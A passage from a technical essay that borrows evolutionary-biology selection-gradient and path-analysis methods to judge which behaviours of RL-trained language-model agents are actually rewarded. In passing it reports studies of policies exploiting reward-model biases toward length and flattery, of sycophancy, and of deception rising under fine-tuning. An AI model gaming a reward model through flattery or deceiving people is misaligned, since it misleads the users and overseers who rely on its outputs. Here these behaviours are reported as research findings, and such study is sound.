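Another remedy in biology is to regress fitness on inherited values, which removes the effects of good and bad surroundings. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, used data on morning glories from 50 inbred lines, with 12 plants of each line grown in a field. Plants of one line share their genes, so differences between lines reveal how the inherited parts of the traits vary with the inherited part of fitness. If s_g holds the genetic covariances between traits and relative fitness, the gradients are

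β_g = G⁻¹s_g.

The predicted fall in the plants' final size is probably an indirect effect of selection for early flowering. The analysis predicts a fall of 8.6 leaves in the next generation, yet the selection gradient for final size is almost exactly zero. Relative fitness fell by about 0.10 for each day that flowering was delayed, and late-flowering lines also grew larger. The genetic covariance between the two traits is 88, so selection on flowering time accounts for a fall of about 88 × 0.10, or nearly 9 leaves. But the 95% interval for the final-size gradient is ±0.0023. Multiplied by the trait's genetic variance of about 3,300, that allows a direct contribution of up to 7.6 leaves either way, so the data don't exclude a large direct effect.

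This remedy works poorly for trained policies. All differences between finished policies, including those due to progress, lie in their parameters, so there is no uninherited part to remove. The closest equivalent would treat each set of initial parameters as an inbred line. An investigator would train several runs from each of many initialisations, then regress each initialisation's average return on its average behaviours. This averages out luck in data order and exploration, but an initialisation that learns quickly will still be ahead in all of its runs. Fine-tuned models usually start from the same network, so there are very few initialisations to compare.

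A different idea from biology seems more useful. Dobson, Pick and colleagues, in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, point out that if a trait really causes fitness, its slope should be the same at every level of variation. An extra kilogram of antler should help a stag equally whether the comparison is with another stag or with his own antlers in another year. (The slope between yearly averages is an exception if stags need only outdo their current rivals.)

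Dobson and colleagues test this on red deer from the Scottish island of Rum, using records from 1974 to 2020. In standard deviation units, an ordinary regression of breeding success on antler weight gives a slope of 0.51. The slope is 0.64 between males and 0.46 within the same male across years, close enough to be consistent with a causal effect. However, when they use a pedigree to split the differences between males into genetic and lasting environmental parts, the slope is 0.11 for the genetic part, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.57, and 0.94 for the environmental part. They consider two explanations. Heavy antlers may help stags breed while the genes for them also carry some disadvantage, or the antlers may mostly reflect a stag's good circumstances.

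The regression can be run across different seeds, different checkpoints of one run, or perturbed copies of one checkpoint. Some seeds have progressed further than others, just as later checkpoints have, and this distorts both slopes in the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Perturbed copies all start from the same point in training. In the invented example, a slope of 0.44 across seeds and about zero across copies would count strongly against a causal reading of the slope across seeds. It wouldn't be conclusive, because the slope can differ between policies, for instance when selection on the behaviour has already ended.

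### What a handful of runs can tell

Published seed studies are small. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three search agents (language models that look up information before answering) with five seeds each. Its own method and one rival had average scores of 0.428 and 0.429, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.008 and 0.007. The paper calls five seeds a modest sample, given how much reinforcement learning varies. The narrow spread also makes a regression on behaviour harder, because there is hardly any variation in score to explain.

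Some behaviours vary far more across seeds, and others do not vary at all. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same recipe for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All the reasoning was in Greek in every run, so the regression could not estimate an effect for that behaviour. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, and was higher in the more accurate runs. A common cause, or chance in a sample of three, is a much more plausible explanation than that the model became more accurate by leaving out the line the scorer looks for. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each recipe, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

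Differences between seeds can also exceed the effect of changing the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. The "dependence gap", its measure of behavioural dependence, was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the faithfulness reward. Each run's result, including the negative one, was statistically significant by its own controls. With only one run of each, a researcher could have concluded that the faithfulness reward raised the gap, lowered it or made no difference, depending on the seeds.

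Other behaviours vary less between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) put three models through five training sequences and measured how much each model's answers agreed with Democratic positions. With three seeds, the typical standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. An investigator therefore can't assume that seed noise measured for one model and sequence applies to another.

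The regression overfits more easily as behaviours are added. With five runs and four behaviours, the fitted returns match the real ones exactly, whatever the data. With three behaviours unrelated to return, the regression explains on average 75% of the variance across five runs and 33% across ten. Even for a single behaviour, the correlation with return must exceed 0.88 in five runs, or 0.63 in ten, to be significant at the 5% level. A confounded slope can easily pass this test. In the progress example, ten runs would typically give an interval of roughly 0.44 ± 0.4.

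Kingsolver and colleagues found in their 2001 survey that published selection gradients tend to shrink as studies get larger. Hersch and Phillips showed that publication bias could explain this, since an estimate from a small study is significant only if it is large. Anyone who scores twenty behaviours on ten runs and reports only the striking ones will exaggerate their selection gradients in the same way.

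### Runs with equal returns

Two runs can be enough to show that a behaviour was not needed to earn the reward. If one run has the behaviour, the other lacks it, and both earn the same return, then a policy can earn that return without the behaviour. No confounder can overturn this conclusion, because it does not depend on why the runs differ. The investigator only has to measure both policies accurately, on the same tasks and with the training reward.

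Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide many candidates for such pairs. They ran two standard algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with 10 seeds each. Returns were high overall, but the policies' action probabilities differed greatly between seeds. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, they filmed three policies for 25 steps from the same starting state. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. All three came from an algorithm that performs well on the task, so a good return probably does not require any one of these openings. Hussing and colleagues also developed a training method that, at suitable settings, reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with little or no loss of return.

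A behaviour can be unnecessary without being a hitchhiker. One coding agent might catch its mistakes by running tests and another by rereading its code, and both might pass equally often. Testing is then a targeted behaviour in the first agent, although the second does without it. The comparison is more informative about direct effects if the runs also match on every other measured behaviour. Suppose two such runs differ by 5 units of commenting, and their returns agree to within 0.01. The slope for commenting is then at most 0.01/5 = 0.002 in magnitude, unless some unmeasured difference offsets its effect. Saved checkpoints make suitable pairs easier to find, because an investigator can compare the runs at the point where each first reached a given return.

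Failing to find a pair is weak evidence that the behaviour was needed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every policy trained independently with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, patrolled near the sea floor. The paper's method trains eight policies together and pushes their behaviours apart. In four of five repetitions, the best policy in the group stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained one, so the game didn't require patrolling the floor. Ordinary seeds may all produce whichever behaviour is easiest to learn, so a search for counterexamples should deliberately push runs away from it. The same caution applies to the finding of Zhang and colleagues, who cite earlier work in which a model could learn the narrow bad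 behaviour without the broad kind, but less easily.

### Couplings that recur

Comparing seeds also helps check whether a coupling was an accident. If comments lengthened along with testing in one run, that run's initial parameters might have tied the two together by chance. Suppose comments were equally likely to shorten or lengthen in each run. They would lengthen in all of five runs about 3% of the time, and in all of ten about 0.1%. A consistent joint rise therefore points to something the runs share. This could be a coupling that the architecture or the data produces every time, or a reward that favours both behaviours directly, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

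Fine-tuned runs also share their starting model, so an accident of that model's earlier training may appear in all ten seeds. Using different starting models is a stronger test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and found that deception increased particularly consistently across models, while other changes varied considerably. An accident in one model's training doesn't explain that consistency well. However, each of the 104 combinations of model and dataset had only one seed, because more would have taken too much computing time. If two models differ in some other behaviour, we can't tell whether the model or the seed is the cause.

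Repeating each setting with several seeds separates the setting's effect from luck. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained language models to write code, with three seeds at each of two model sizes, and varied which tests counted during training. At the larger size, the strictest filter and the full set of tests led to benchmark pass rates of 61.7% and 61.6%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points. But programs from models trained with the strict filter exceeded the resource limits more often, and did so consistently across seeds at both sizes. Because this difference was so stable, the choice of training tests is a far better explanation for it than luck.

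## When does a hitchhiker look targeted?

A hitchhiker can look targeted when a regression attributes to it return that something else produced. Differences in training progress cause this error when the regression compares seeds, and an investigator can avoid that problem by comparing perturbed copies of one checkpoint instead. An unmeasured behaviour can still cause the error, because the copies differ in every habit the parameters influence and the investigator will have scored only a few.

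### A missing behaviour

Call the missing behaviour u. Its slope β_u is what one extra unit of u adds to the return with everything else fixed, and the vector k lists its couplings to the measured behaviours. With parameter changes in units of σ, as before, the covariances of the measured behaviours with the return are

S = Kβ + kβ_u.

The regression multiplies S by K⁻¹, just as it would if nothing were missing, and so gives

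β̂ = β + K⁻¹kβ_u.

Statisticians call the last term *omitted-variable bias*, and adding more copies doesn't shrink it. Each entry of K⁻¹k is how much u tends to rise across the copies when one measured behaviour rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Multiplying by β_u converts that amount into return.

In the coding example, K = [[4, 3], [3, 9]], testing has a slope of 0.5 and comments have no effect. Now add an invented third habit, re-reading the task before submitting, which nobody has scored. Let its slope be 0.4, its self-coupling 1, and its coupling 2 with commenting and 0 with testing. Then k = (0, 2) and

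K⁻¹k = (−6/27, 8/27) = (−0.22, 0.30)

β̂ = (0.5 − 0.09, 0 + 0.12) = (0.41, 0.12).

Comments now look targeted because, at a given level of testing, copies that comment one unit more also re-read 0.30 of a unit more, and the regression attributes the effect of that re-reading to comments. The slope for testing is wrong too, even though testing and re-reading aren't coupled. More testing usually comes with longer comments, so when a copy tests more without commenting more, some other parameter change has offset the usual increase in comments, and that change tends to reduce re-reading.

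The estimates depend on which behaviours the investigator includes:

| Behaviours in the regression | Testing | Commenting | Re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.50 | – | – |
| Commenting only | – | 0.26 | – |
| Testing and commenting | 0.41 | 0.12 | – |
| All three | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |

Adding testing to the regression on comments removes about half of the false slope, but adding comments to the regression on testing makes a correct estimate worse. So including another behaviour doesn't necessarily bring every slope closer to the truth.

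The covariances are still right. The next plain gradient step will raise comments in proportion to 2.3, of which 1.5 comes from testing and 0.8 from re-reading. The regression instead attributes 1.07 of the 2.3 (9 × 0.12) to direct selection on comments.

### A good fit doesn't settle it

If nothing else affects the return, its variance across the copies in this example is 1.16, and testing and commenting explain 1.09 of it, or 94%. The fit is this good without re-reading partly because comments stand in for it, so an investigator could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing important is missing. With 300 copies, the standard error for commenting would be about 0.006, so the false slope of 0.12 would be about 20 standard errors from zero.

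A poor fit doesn't show that the slopes are wrong, either. If the missing habit had a slope of 2 and no coupling to testing or commenting, the regression would explain only a fifth of the variance in return, but both slopes would still be right on average.

What a good fit does do is limit how a false slope could have arisen. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals, and V_j the part of behaviour j's variance that the other measured behaviours can't predict. Let ρ be the correlation between the missing behaviour and behaviour j with the other measured behaviours held fixed. The largest possible bias is then

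(s/√V_j) × |ρ|/√(1 − ρ²),

which occurs when the missing behaviour accounts for all of the unexplained variance. In the example, s is 0.26 and V_j is 6.75, so a false slope of 0.12 requires a correlation of at least 0.77. If s were 2, a correlation of 0.15 would be enough. An investigator who finds a positive slope for comments can report this threshold, and readers can judge whether some unmeasured habit might track comments that closely.

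In language models, length and flattery can increase together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Beigi and colleagues of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. When a policy learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or flattery, the other increased too. If a reward model rewarded only flattery, a regression that included length but not flattery could therefore make length look targeted. The two can also move in opposite directions. In work by Ibrahim and colleagues, which the same paper cites, models fine-tuned to be warmer became more sycophantic but wrote shorter answers (734 characters compared with 877). In that case, the same omission would make length look penalised.

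### Behaviours that nearly always occur together

A coding agent that runs the tests will usually mention them in its summary. If a reviewer model reads the summary, either running the tests or mentioning them could have earned the reward. Measuring both behaviours does little to show which one was rewarded if they almost always occur together.

Suppose testing and mentioning the tests have a correlation of 0.98 across copies, and their true slopes, in standard deviation units, are 0.5 and zero. With 300 copies and residuals of standard deviation 2 (invented numbers again), each slope has a standard error of 0.58, because of the variance inflation described earlier. The sum of the two slopes has a standard error of only 0.12, so the data show clearly that the pair is rewarded, but they give very little evidence about which behaviour is responsible. In about a third of such samples, mentioning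 the tests would get the larger estimated slope.

Reporting this result with its full interval shows that it is undecided. An analyst can be misled by trying to simplify the regression, for example by dropping whichever behaviour has the smaller slope and refitting. A third of the time, this would leave only the hitchhiker, now with a slope of about 0.5 that is more than four standard errors from zero.

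Another common remedy is to replace correlated traits with *principal components*, which are uncorrelated combinations of them, and to discard the combinations that barely vary. Here the main component is the sum of the two behaviours and the minor one is their difference. Discarding the difference divides the credit equally, so each behaviour gets a slope of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, and both look targeted. But only the difference could have distinguished the two slopes, and discarding it amounts to assuming that they are equal.

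### Behaviours measured badly

Random error in one behaviour's score lowers its own slope and passes some of the credit to whatever is correlated with it. In the original two-behaviour example, add independent error of variance e to the testing score and measure comments exactly. The covariances with return stay at 2 and 1.5, because the error is unrelated to return, but the variance of the testing score rises from 4 to 4 + e. The regression now gives

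β̂_testing = 13.5/(27 + 9e)

β̂_commenting = 1.5e/(27 + 9e).

With no error, these are 0.5 and 0. When e is 4, so that half of the variance in the testing score is noise, they are 0.21 and 0.10. As the error grows further, the slope for commenting approaches 0.17, its value when testing is left out of the regression.

That much noise would not be unusual, because testing is a yes-or-no event in each episode. If a copy tests in about half of its episodes and the investigator runs 100, the observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the copies' true rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the observed variance is noise. Comment length is easier to measure, since a program can count the characters and the average often stabilises after a few episodes. A hitchhiker that is easy to count can therefore look more targeted than a targeted behaviour that is hard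 to score.

This may have happened in research on human preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. These people had also said how much they valued seven attributes, such as being factual and informative, and the researchers designed a measure of each that a program could compute from the text. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as these measures were.

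People might simply like long, formatted answers, or length could appear to matter because it correlates with informativeness, which is much harder to compute from text. Another of the study's results supports the second explanation. People who valued an attribute preferred responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on the computed measure. The measures apparently missed much of what readers perceived.

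Errors in scoring one behaviour can also depend on another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses tended to get higher sycophancy scores. The rank correlation was 0.18 across 1,200 responses, and 0.55 among responses to prompts that invoked an authority. The judges may have overrated long responses, or long responses may have contained more flattery. For one type of prompt the correlation was slightly negative, which counts against a pure length bias. If judges do overrate long responses, rewarding length alone would make sycophancy look targeted in any regression that left length out.

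### A provisional hypothesis

Biologists raised these problems soon after Lande and Arnold's paper appeared. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987), in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection*, warned that strongly correlated traits and unmeasured influences on fitness could make gradients much harder to interpret. They accepted regression as a way to assess selection for predicting the response to it, but thought experiments were much better for learning what a trait does. In a passage Svensson quotes, they write that the causal question "cannot be answered conclusively by an observational approach". They regarded even a statistically significant gradient as a provisional hypothesis.

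Defenders of the method mostly accept this. Svensson agrees that statistics alone can't establish causation, and describes several ways to strengthen the evidence from a gradient. Besides adding an animal's condition to the regression, biologists can fit a path model, in which they specify how the traits affect one another. Where they can alter the trait, they can test the hypothesis directly. In 1982, Malte Andersson cut and glued the tail feathers of male long-tailed widowbirds and found that longer tails increased mating success, regardless of how much the males' condition contributed to the natural correlation. Biologists can't easily swap a finch's beak, so they rely on careful observation and on studies of how the beak works.

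So the two sides disagree less about logic than about how much weight to give an untested gradient. In a wild population, an experiment may take years or be impossible, so an untested gradient may be the best evidence available. There is less excuse for relying on one with a trained policy, because an investigator can copy the policy, alter it and run it again.

Current practice has added better ways to check a gradient with observational data. The *multi-response models* that Dobson and colleagues recommend treat fitness and the traits as joint outcomes, whereas an ordinary regression treats the traits as known exactly. The model estimates how the outcomes vary together at each level of the data. For a single trait, dividing the covariance with fitness at level l by the trait's variance V_l at that level gives a separate slope β_l. The ordinary slope is a weighted average of these,

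β = Σ_l β_l V_l/V,

where V is the trait's total variance. If the trait itself causes the difference in fitness, the slopes should normally agree.

An investigator could apply this to perturbed copies by running every copy several times on each task. The model would then separate real differences between copies from luck between attempts, so a well measured behaviour would not get credit that belongs to a badly measured one. It would also provide a check for behaviours left out of the analysis. In the example with re-reading, comments have a slope of 0.12 between copies. If a copy's attempts at the same task did no better when its comments were longer, that slope would probably come from something else that differs between copies. The check would fail if re-reading and commenting also rose together from one attempt to the next.

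The comparison gave Dobson and colleagues an idea of what to measure next in the red deer. They suspect that the steep environmental slope comes from lasting differences in where the males feed in winter, but the males feed outside the study area then, and the only evidence is chance sightings. The method also needs larger samples than ordinary regression, and they stress that the patterns it finds are still correlations.

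### What wins a vote?

Regressions of human preference on features of answers show how much the choice of controls can matter. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, shows a user two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote*, analysed 137,113 of these votes, covering 116 models. Their model for the probability that answer A wins is

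P(A wins) = σ(b_A − b_B + Σ_f γ_f Δf),

where σ is the logistic function and b_A and b_B measure the general popularity of the two models. Δf is the difference between the answers in feature f, in standard deviations, and γ_f is the slope for that feature.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when each feature increases by one standard deviation. The first column of results includes only that feature, and the second includes all five. The third adds length and measures of language, such as vocabulary variety and reading ease.

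| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

(The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements and limits the influence of extreme differences. On those votes, the figure for bold text before adding length and language was +20.4%.)

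Lists come closest to a hitchhiker that first looked targeted. Their association with winning was clearly significant with the other formatting features included (interval 4.5% to 9.0%), but not after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. Sentence length is an even more striking case. Longer average sentences went with 23.7% higher odds of winning before adjusting for the models' general popularity, and 2.3% higher odds afterward, which is indistinguishable from zero. Popular models tended to write longer sentences, and voters seem to have liked those models for other reasons.

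Adding length and language to the formatting model cut the association for bold text by nearly half, but raised the share of votes it classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. The small improvement in fit was therefore a poor indication of how much the associations had changed.

The smallest figure may be too small, however, because a longer answer may be more complete, and controlling for length then removes part of what voters valued. Zilinskas and colleagues compared model rankings adjusted for formatting with seven capability tests. The adjustment didn't improve agreement with any of the tests, though none of the differences was conclusive. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether formatting sways voters or accompanies better answers, and recommend an experiment that varies the formatting but not the content.

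*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) comes closer to the regression of return on behaviour, because it regresses the reward in three reinforcement learning environments on features of the text written by 11 policy models. Mentioning a professional lowered the reward in two environments and slightly raised it in the third. A slope estimated with one reward may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

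Both of these studies analyse responses or pairs of responses rather than policies. If a feature raises the reward of each response by a fixed amount, raising a policy's average use of that feature raises its return at the same rate, so the true slope is the same for responses and policies. The biases can still differ. Across responses, the bias depends on which features tend to occur in the same answer, while across perturbed copies it depends on which average behaviours change together when the parameters change. For instance, bold text might be unrelated to correctness among one model's answers, even though parameter changes that increase bold text also tend to make the model more accurate. Controls that are adequate for responses may therefore be inadequate for copies. The French study's terms for general popularity also absorb all stable differences between models, and a regression across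 policies can use only differences between policies.

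## When does a useful behaviour look like a hitchhiker?

Controlling for one behaviour can hide the value of another that works through it. Suppose the coding agent often encounters failed tests and can open the log, where the program records what went wrong. Suppose also that each extra unit of opening the log raises the rate at which the agent fixes the bug by 0.6, and each extra unit of fixing raises the return by 0.5. If opening the log does nothing else, its total effect on the return is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

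Regressing return on both behaviours gives β = 0.5 for fixing the bug and β = 0 for opening the log. The zero slope is correct, because among copies that fix equally many bugs, those that open the log more often earn no more. But much of the agent's reward depends on reading the log, so an investigator who classifies any behaviour with a zero slope as a hitchhiker will wrongly conclude that log-reading came along by accident. Adding copies would only narrow the interval around zero, and the equivalence test would pass.

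Taken literally, the definition of a targeted behaviour has the same weakness, because holding the fix rate constant removes the only way the log can help. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, use a slope that avoids this, the *causal derivative*, which holds constant only the variables that the trait does not influence. By that standard, opening the log has a slope of 0.3 and is targeted.

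Leaving bug-fixing out of the regression would also give 0.3, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose shared parameters tie long comments to bug-fixing as strongly as cause and effect ties opening the log to it. If opening the log and commenting each have a self-coupling of 1, each has a coupling of 0.6 with fixing and a covariance of 0.3 with the return. A regression that includes fixing gives each a slope of zero. If an investigator leaves fixing out and tests the two behaviours one at a time, each gets a slope of 0.3. Both methods therefore give opening the log, which is useful, the same slope as commenting, which is a hitchhiker.

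### Effects along a path

Biologists know the problem from anatomy. If a snake's jaw bones affect its survival only through what it can swallow, a regression of survival on both the bones and swallowing ability will show no effect of the bones. Arnold (1983), in *Morphology, Performance and Fitness*, proposed measuring the two links separately. The *performance gradient* is the slope of an ability on a trait, with the other traits held fixed. For the snakes, the ability might be the largest prey an animal can swallow, which biologists can measure in a laboratory by offering a series of meals. The *fitness gradient* is the slope of relative fitness on that ability. To measure it, biologists have to mark the snakes, release them and see which survive.

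The selection gradient for the bone is the product of the two, just as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the log. If a trait affects two abilities, its selection gradient is the sum of the products along both paths. Arnold saw a practical advantage in the split, since researchers can do the laboratory half even when they can't follow the animals in the wild. If all the bones mattered only for swallowing, their performance gradients alone would be enough to rank them by strength of selection, though he expected such cases to be rare.

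The multiplication rule comes from *path analysis*, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed to interpret correlations among several causes. The investigator draws an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, runs a regression for every variable that has arrows pointing at it, and multiplies the slopes along each path. Kingsolver and Schemske (1991) describe how Stanton and colleagues used the method to study what helps wild radish plants father seeds. The number of pollen grains had a small negative direct effect but a rather large positive indirect effect, mostly because plants with more pollen got more visits from small bees. Someone looking only at the direct effect would have concluded that extra pollen was slightly harmful.

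Kingsolver and Schemske also warn against deleting a variable because its direct effect isn't statistically significant. They imagine a trait with a direct effect of 0.36 and an indirect effect through two links of 0.6 each, which is also 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). The direct effect may not be significant even when both links are. Deleting the trait would then remove an indirect effect of the same size.

Morrissey (2014), in *Selection and evolution of causally-covarying traits*, built these path effects into the theory of selection. Let b be a matrix with the direct effect of each trait on each other trait. The matrix

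Φ = (I − b)⁻¹

adds up the products along every path from one trait to another. The *extended selection gradients*, which measure each trait's total effect on relative fitness, are then

τ = Φᵀβ.

(Morrissey's symbol is η, which here already stands for the step size.) For the log, this gives τ = 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Morrissey argues that τ is closer than β to Sober's "selection for", because β doesn't distinguish a trait that works through another trait from one merely correlated with that other trait.

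The difference between direct and total effects can be large in real data. Among 1,284 female Soay lambs, birth weight had a direct gradient of 0.033 for surviving the first winter (standard error about 0.021). But lambs born heavier were also heavier in August, and August weight had a gradient of 0.174. Including that path gives birth weight a total gradient of 0.096, more than four standard errors from zero. In wild oats grown in a greenhouse, the direct and total effects of plant mass had opposite signs. Each extra gram had a direct effect of −0.014 on relative fitness, which Morrissey attributes to the resources needed to maintain tissue that bears no seed. Larger plants also had more and heavier seed-bearing shoots, and the total effect was +0.034.

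A path can also reduce a trait's value. In *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size*, Janeiro, Henshaw and colleagues (2025) studied Soay lambs, some of which become pregnant in their first autumn. Heavier lambs are more likely to become pregnant, but pregnancy cuts an average-weight lamb's chance of surviving the year from 50% to 24%. An extra kilogram raised relative fitness by 0.29 with pregnancy held fixed, but by only 0.26 when its effect through pregnancy was included. Pregnancy and survival were still positively correlated, because heavier lambs were more likely both to become pregnant and to survive. A behaviour that looks useful with its consequences held fixed may therefore be less useful, or even harmful, once those consequences are included.

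Path effects enter the coupling matrix as well. Morrissey writes the genetic covariance matrix as G = ΦG_εΦᵀ, where G_ε leaves out whatever covariance arises because one trait affects another. The counterpart in training (an extension added here) is

K = ΦK_εΦᵀ,

where K_ε contains only the coupling through shared parameters. In the log example K_ε has no coupling between opening the log and fixing the bug, while K has 0.6. For a step of size 1, the usual equation Δz = Kβ makes the rise in log-opening a correlated response of 0.6 × 0.5. The alternative, Δz = ΦK_ετ, makes it a direct response of 1 × 0.3. Both predict the same rise, so watching the agent train won't show which description is right.

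### Where the diagram comes from

All of these methods need someone to decide which way the causal arrows point. Wright held that this knowledge has to come mainly from outside the data. He wrote that standard errors can show that a diagram is possible, but not that it is correct. Similarly, Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about what causes what.

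In a study of fruit production in an annual plant, Farris and Lechowicz let the data choose the diagram by keeping only the best predictors from a series of regressions. Kingsolver and Schemske comment that this procedure explains as much variation as possible but is unlikely to find the real relationships. Morrissey warns that when unmeasured influences are present, more data tends to make fit statistics favour overcomplicated diagrams with effects that don't exist. His own oat diagram fit quite well by one index and marginally by another, and he kept it because it rested on expert knowledge of the plant.

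The order of events can determine the direction of some arrows in a path diagram. For the lambs, Morrissey let every earlier trait affect every later one and estimated all the effects, including the small ones. A coding agent's transcript is also ordered, so a log that the agent opens after the repair can't have helped with it. But an agent may open the log, try a repair, fail and open the log again. Average rates over whole episodes then affect each other in both directions, which standard path analysis assumes doesn't happen.

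### Behaviours on fixed states

With a policy, unlike an animal, an investigator can avoid relying on the diagram by placing the policy in a chosen situation and measuring what it would do. The derivation below was added for this report as an illustration and uses invented numbers.

A *state* is all the information an agent has when it chooses an action, which for a language model is the transcript so far. We save three lists of transcripts and use the same lists for every copy of the policy. Transcripts in the first list stop just after a failed test, and p is the policy's average probability of opening the log next. In the second list, the agent has opened the log, and in the third, it has begun a repair without opening it. The probabilities of a correct repair from the second and third lists are q₁ and q₀, respectively.

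If each episode has one failed test, the rate at which the agent fixes bugs is

F = pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀.

With q₁ = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.2, opening the log raises F by 0.6, as before. The investigator now drops F from the list of behaviours and uses p, q₁ and q₀ in its place. The return is

J = 0.5[pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀],

and its slope on p is 0.5(q₁ − q₀) = 0.3. Opening the log has regained its slope, because holding q₁ and q₀ fixed doesn't hold the number of repaired bugs fixed. It fixes only how well the agent repairs a bug from a given starting point, so a copy that opens more logs still repairs more bugs.

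To see what has happened to K, take the gradient of F with respect to the parameters:

∇F = (q₁ − q₀)∇p + p∇q₁ + (1 − p)∇q₀.

Even if opening the log shares no parameters with repairing, ∇F contains 0.6∇p, so the coupling between F and p is 0.6 times the self-coupling of p. The coupling between p and q₁, or between p and q₀, is zero. The dependence through the environment has therefore moved from K to the formula for the return. The coupling between comments and repair skill remains in K because it runs through shared parameters. Opening the log and writing comments looked identical before, but opening the log now has a slope of 0.3. The slope for comments is still zero because they do not appear in the formula for the return.

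The same reasoning works for any yes-or-no choice in a single state:

β = d(Q_yes − Q_no).

Here d is the average number of times an episode reaches the state, and Q_yes and Q_no are the policy's expected rewards from that point on after each choice. In the example, d is 1 and the difference between the two expected rewards is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The investigator doesn't need a causal diagram, because running each copy's episodes produces the consequences of its choices.

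### What fixed states cost

The slopes now depend on which states the investigator saves. Suppose half of the failed tests are crashes, where the log shows the faulty line and opening it raises the reward by 0.3. The other half are timeouts, where the log is empty and opening it lowers the reward by 0.1. Opening the log then has a slope of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for crashes and −0.05 for timeouts. A single score that averages the two probabilities has a slope of 0.10 if both rise by the same amount, but the same rise in the average gives a different slope if they rise by different amounts. Scoring crashes and timeouts separately removes this ambiguity, but the two probabilities will usually be highly correlated across copies, so the investigator needs many more copies to tell their slopes apart.

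Where each transcript stops also affects what is measured. Before opening a log, a language model may write that it should check it. If the saved transcript includes that sentence, nearly every copy will open the log with probability close to 1, and the copies will differ mainly in whether they write the sentence. Stopping before the sentence is also valid, and it counts the reasoning and the action as one behaviour.

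Saved transcripts suit perturbed copies of the parent policy better than separately trained seeds. The parent wrote the transcripts, and a slightly altered copy would have written much the same. A policy from another seed may never reach the states in them, or may react oddly to their unfamiliar style. Its probabilities in those states would be weak evidence of how it earns its own return, since d is zero for a state it never reaches.

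Finally, the remedy requires measuring the skills that F previously summarised. If the investigator measured p but not q₁, any coupling between them would bias the slope for the log, as with any unmeasured behaviour. A correct repair is also hardly a single action. It may take thousands of tokens and include running tests and rereading code, each of which helps through its effect on later steps. An investigator who wants to judge those behaviours has to divide the repair into further states.

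### Behaviours that need a partner

Fixed states do not help when a behaviour raises reward only in combination with another. The slope on p is 0.5(q₁ − q₀), which depends on whether the agent can use what it reads. Early in training the agent may be unable to use logs at all, so q₁ and q₀ are both 0.2 and the slope for opening the log is zero. The slope for the skill of using a log is 0.5p, or 0.01 if the agent opens one after 2% of failed tests. Both slopes are at or near zero, even though an agent that always opened the log and repaired 80% of bugs with it would get a reward of 0.4 on these tasks, compared with 0.1 now.

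The quadratic version of the regression has a product term that measures such combinations, and its true coefficient here is 0.5. Small perturbations make this effect very hard to detect. If p and q₁ vary independently across copies with a standard deviation of 0.01 each, the product term contributes only 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005 to the standard deviation of the return. With residuals of standard deviation 0.01, an estimate three standard errors from zero would require about 360,000 copies. Larger perturbations would reduce that number, up to the point where they damage the policy.

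A useful behaviour can also be made redundant by another behaviour. If rereading the code already catches all of the agent's mistakes, testing does not increase reward, so its selection gradient is zero. Testing would increase reward again if the rereading stopped.

In all these cases, a slope of zero describes the policy as it is now. Lehtonen and Otsuka note that when the links in a path are not straight lines, the causal derivative depends on the current values of the variables in that path. Henshaw, Morrissey and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying the causal pathways contributing to natural selection*, extended path analysis to cover such curves and interactions, so biologists can estimate how each path's effect changes with circumstances. In the Soay sheep, the extended gradient for early pregnancy was 0.03 at the lowest population density on record and −1.75 at the highest, so biologists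 who studied only uncrowded years would have found early pregnancy almost harmless.

### Behaviours near their ceiling

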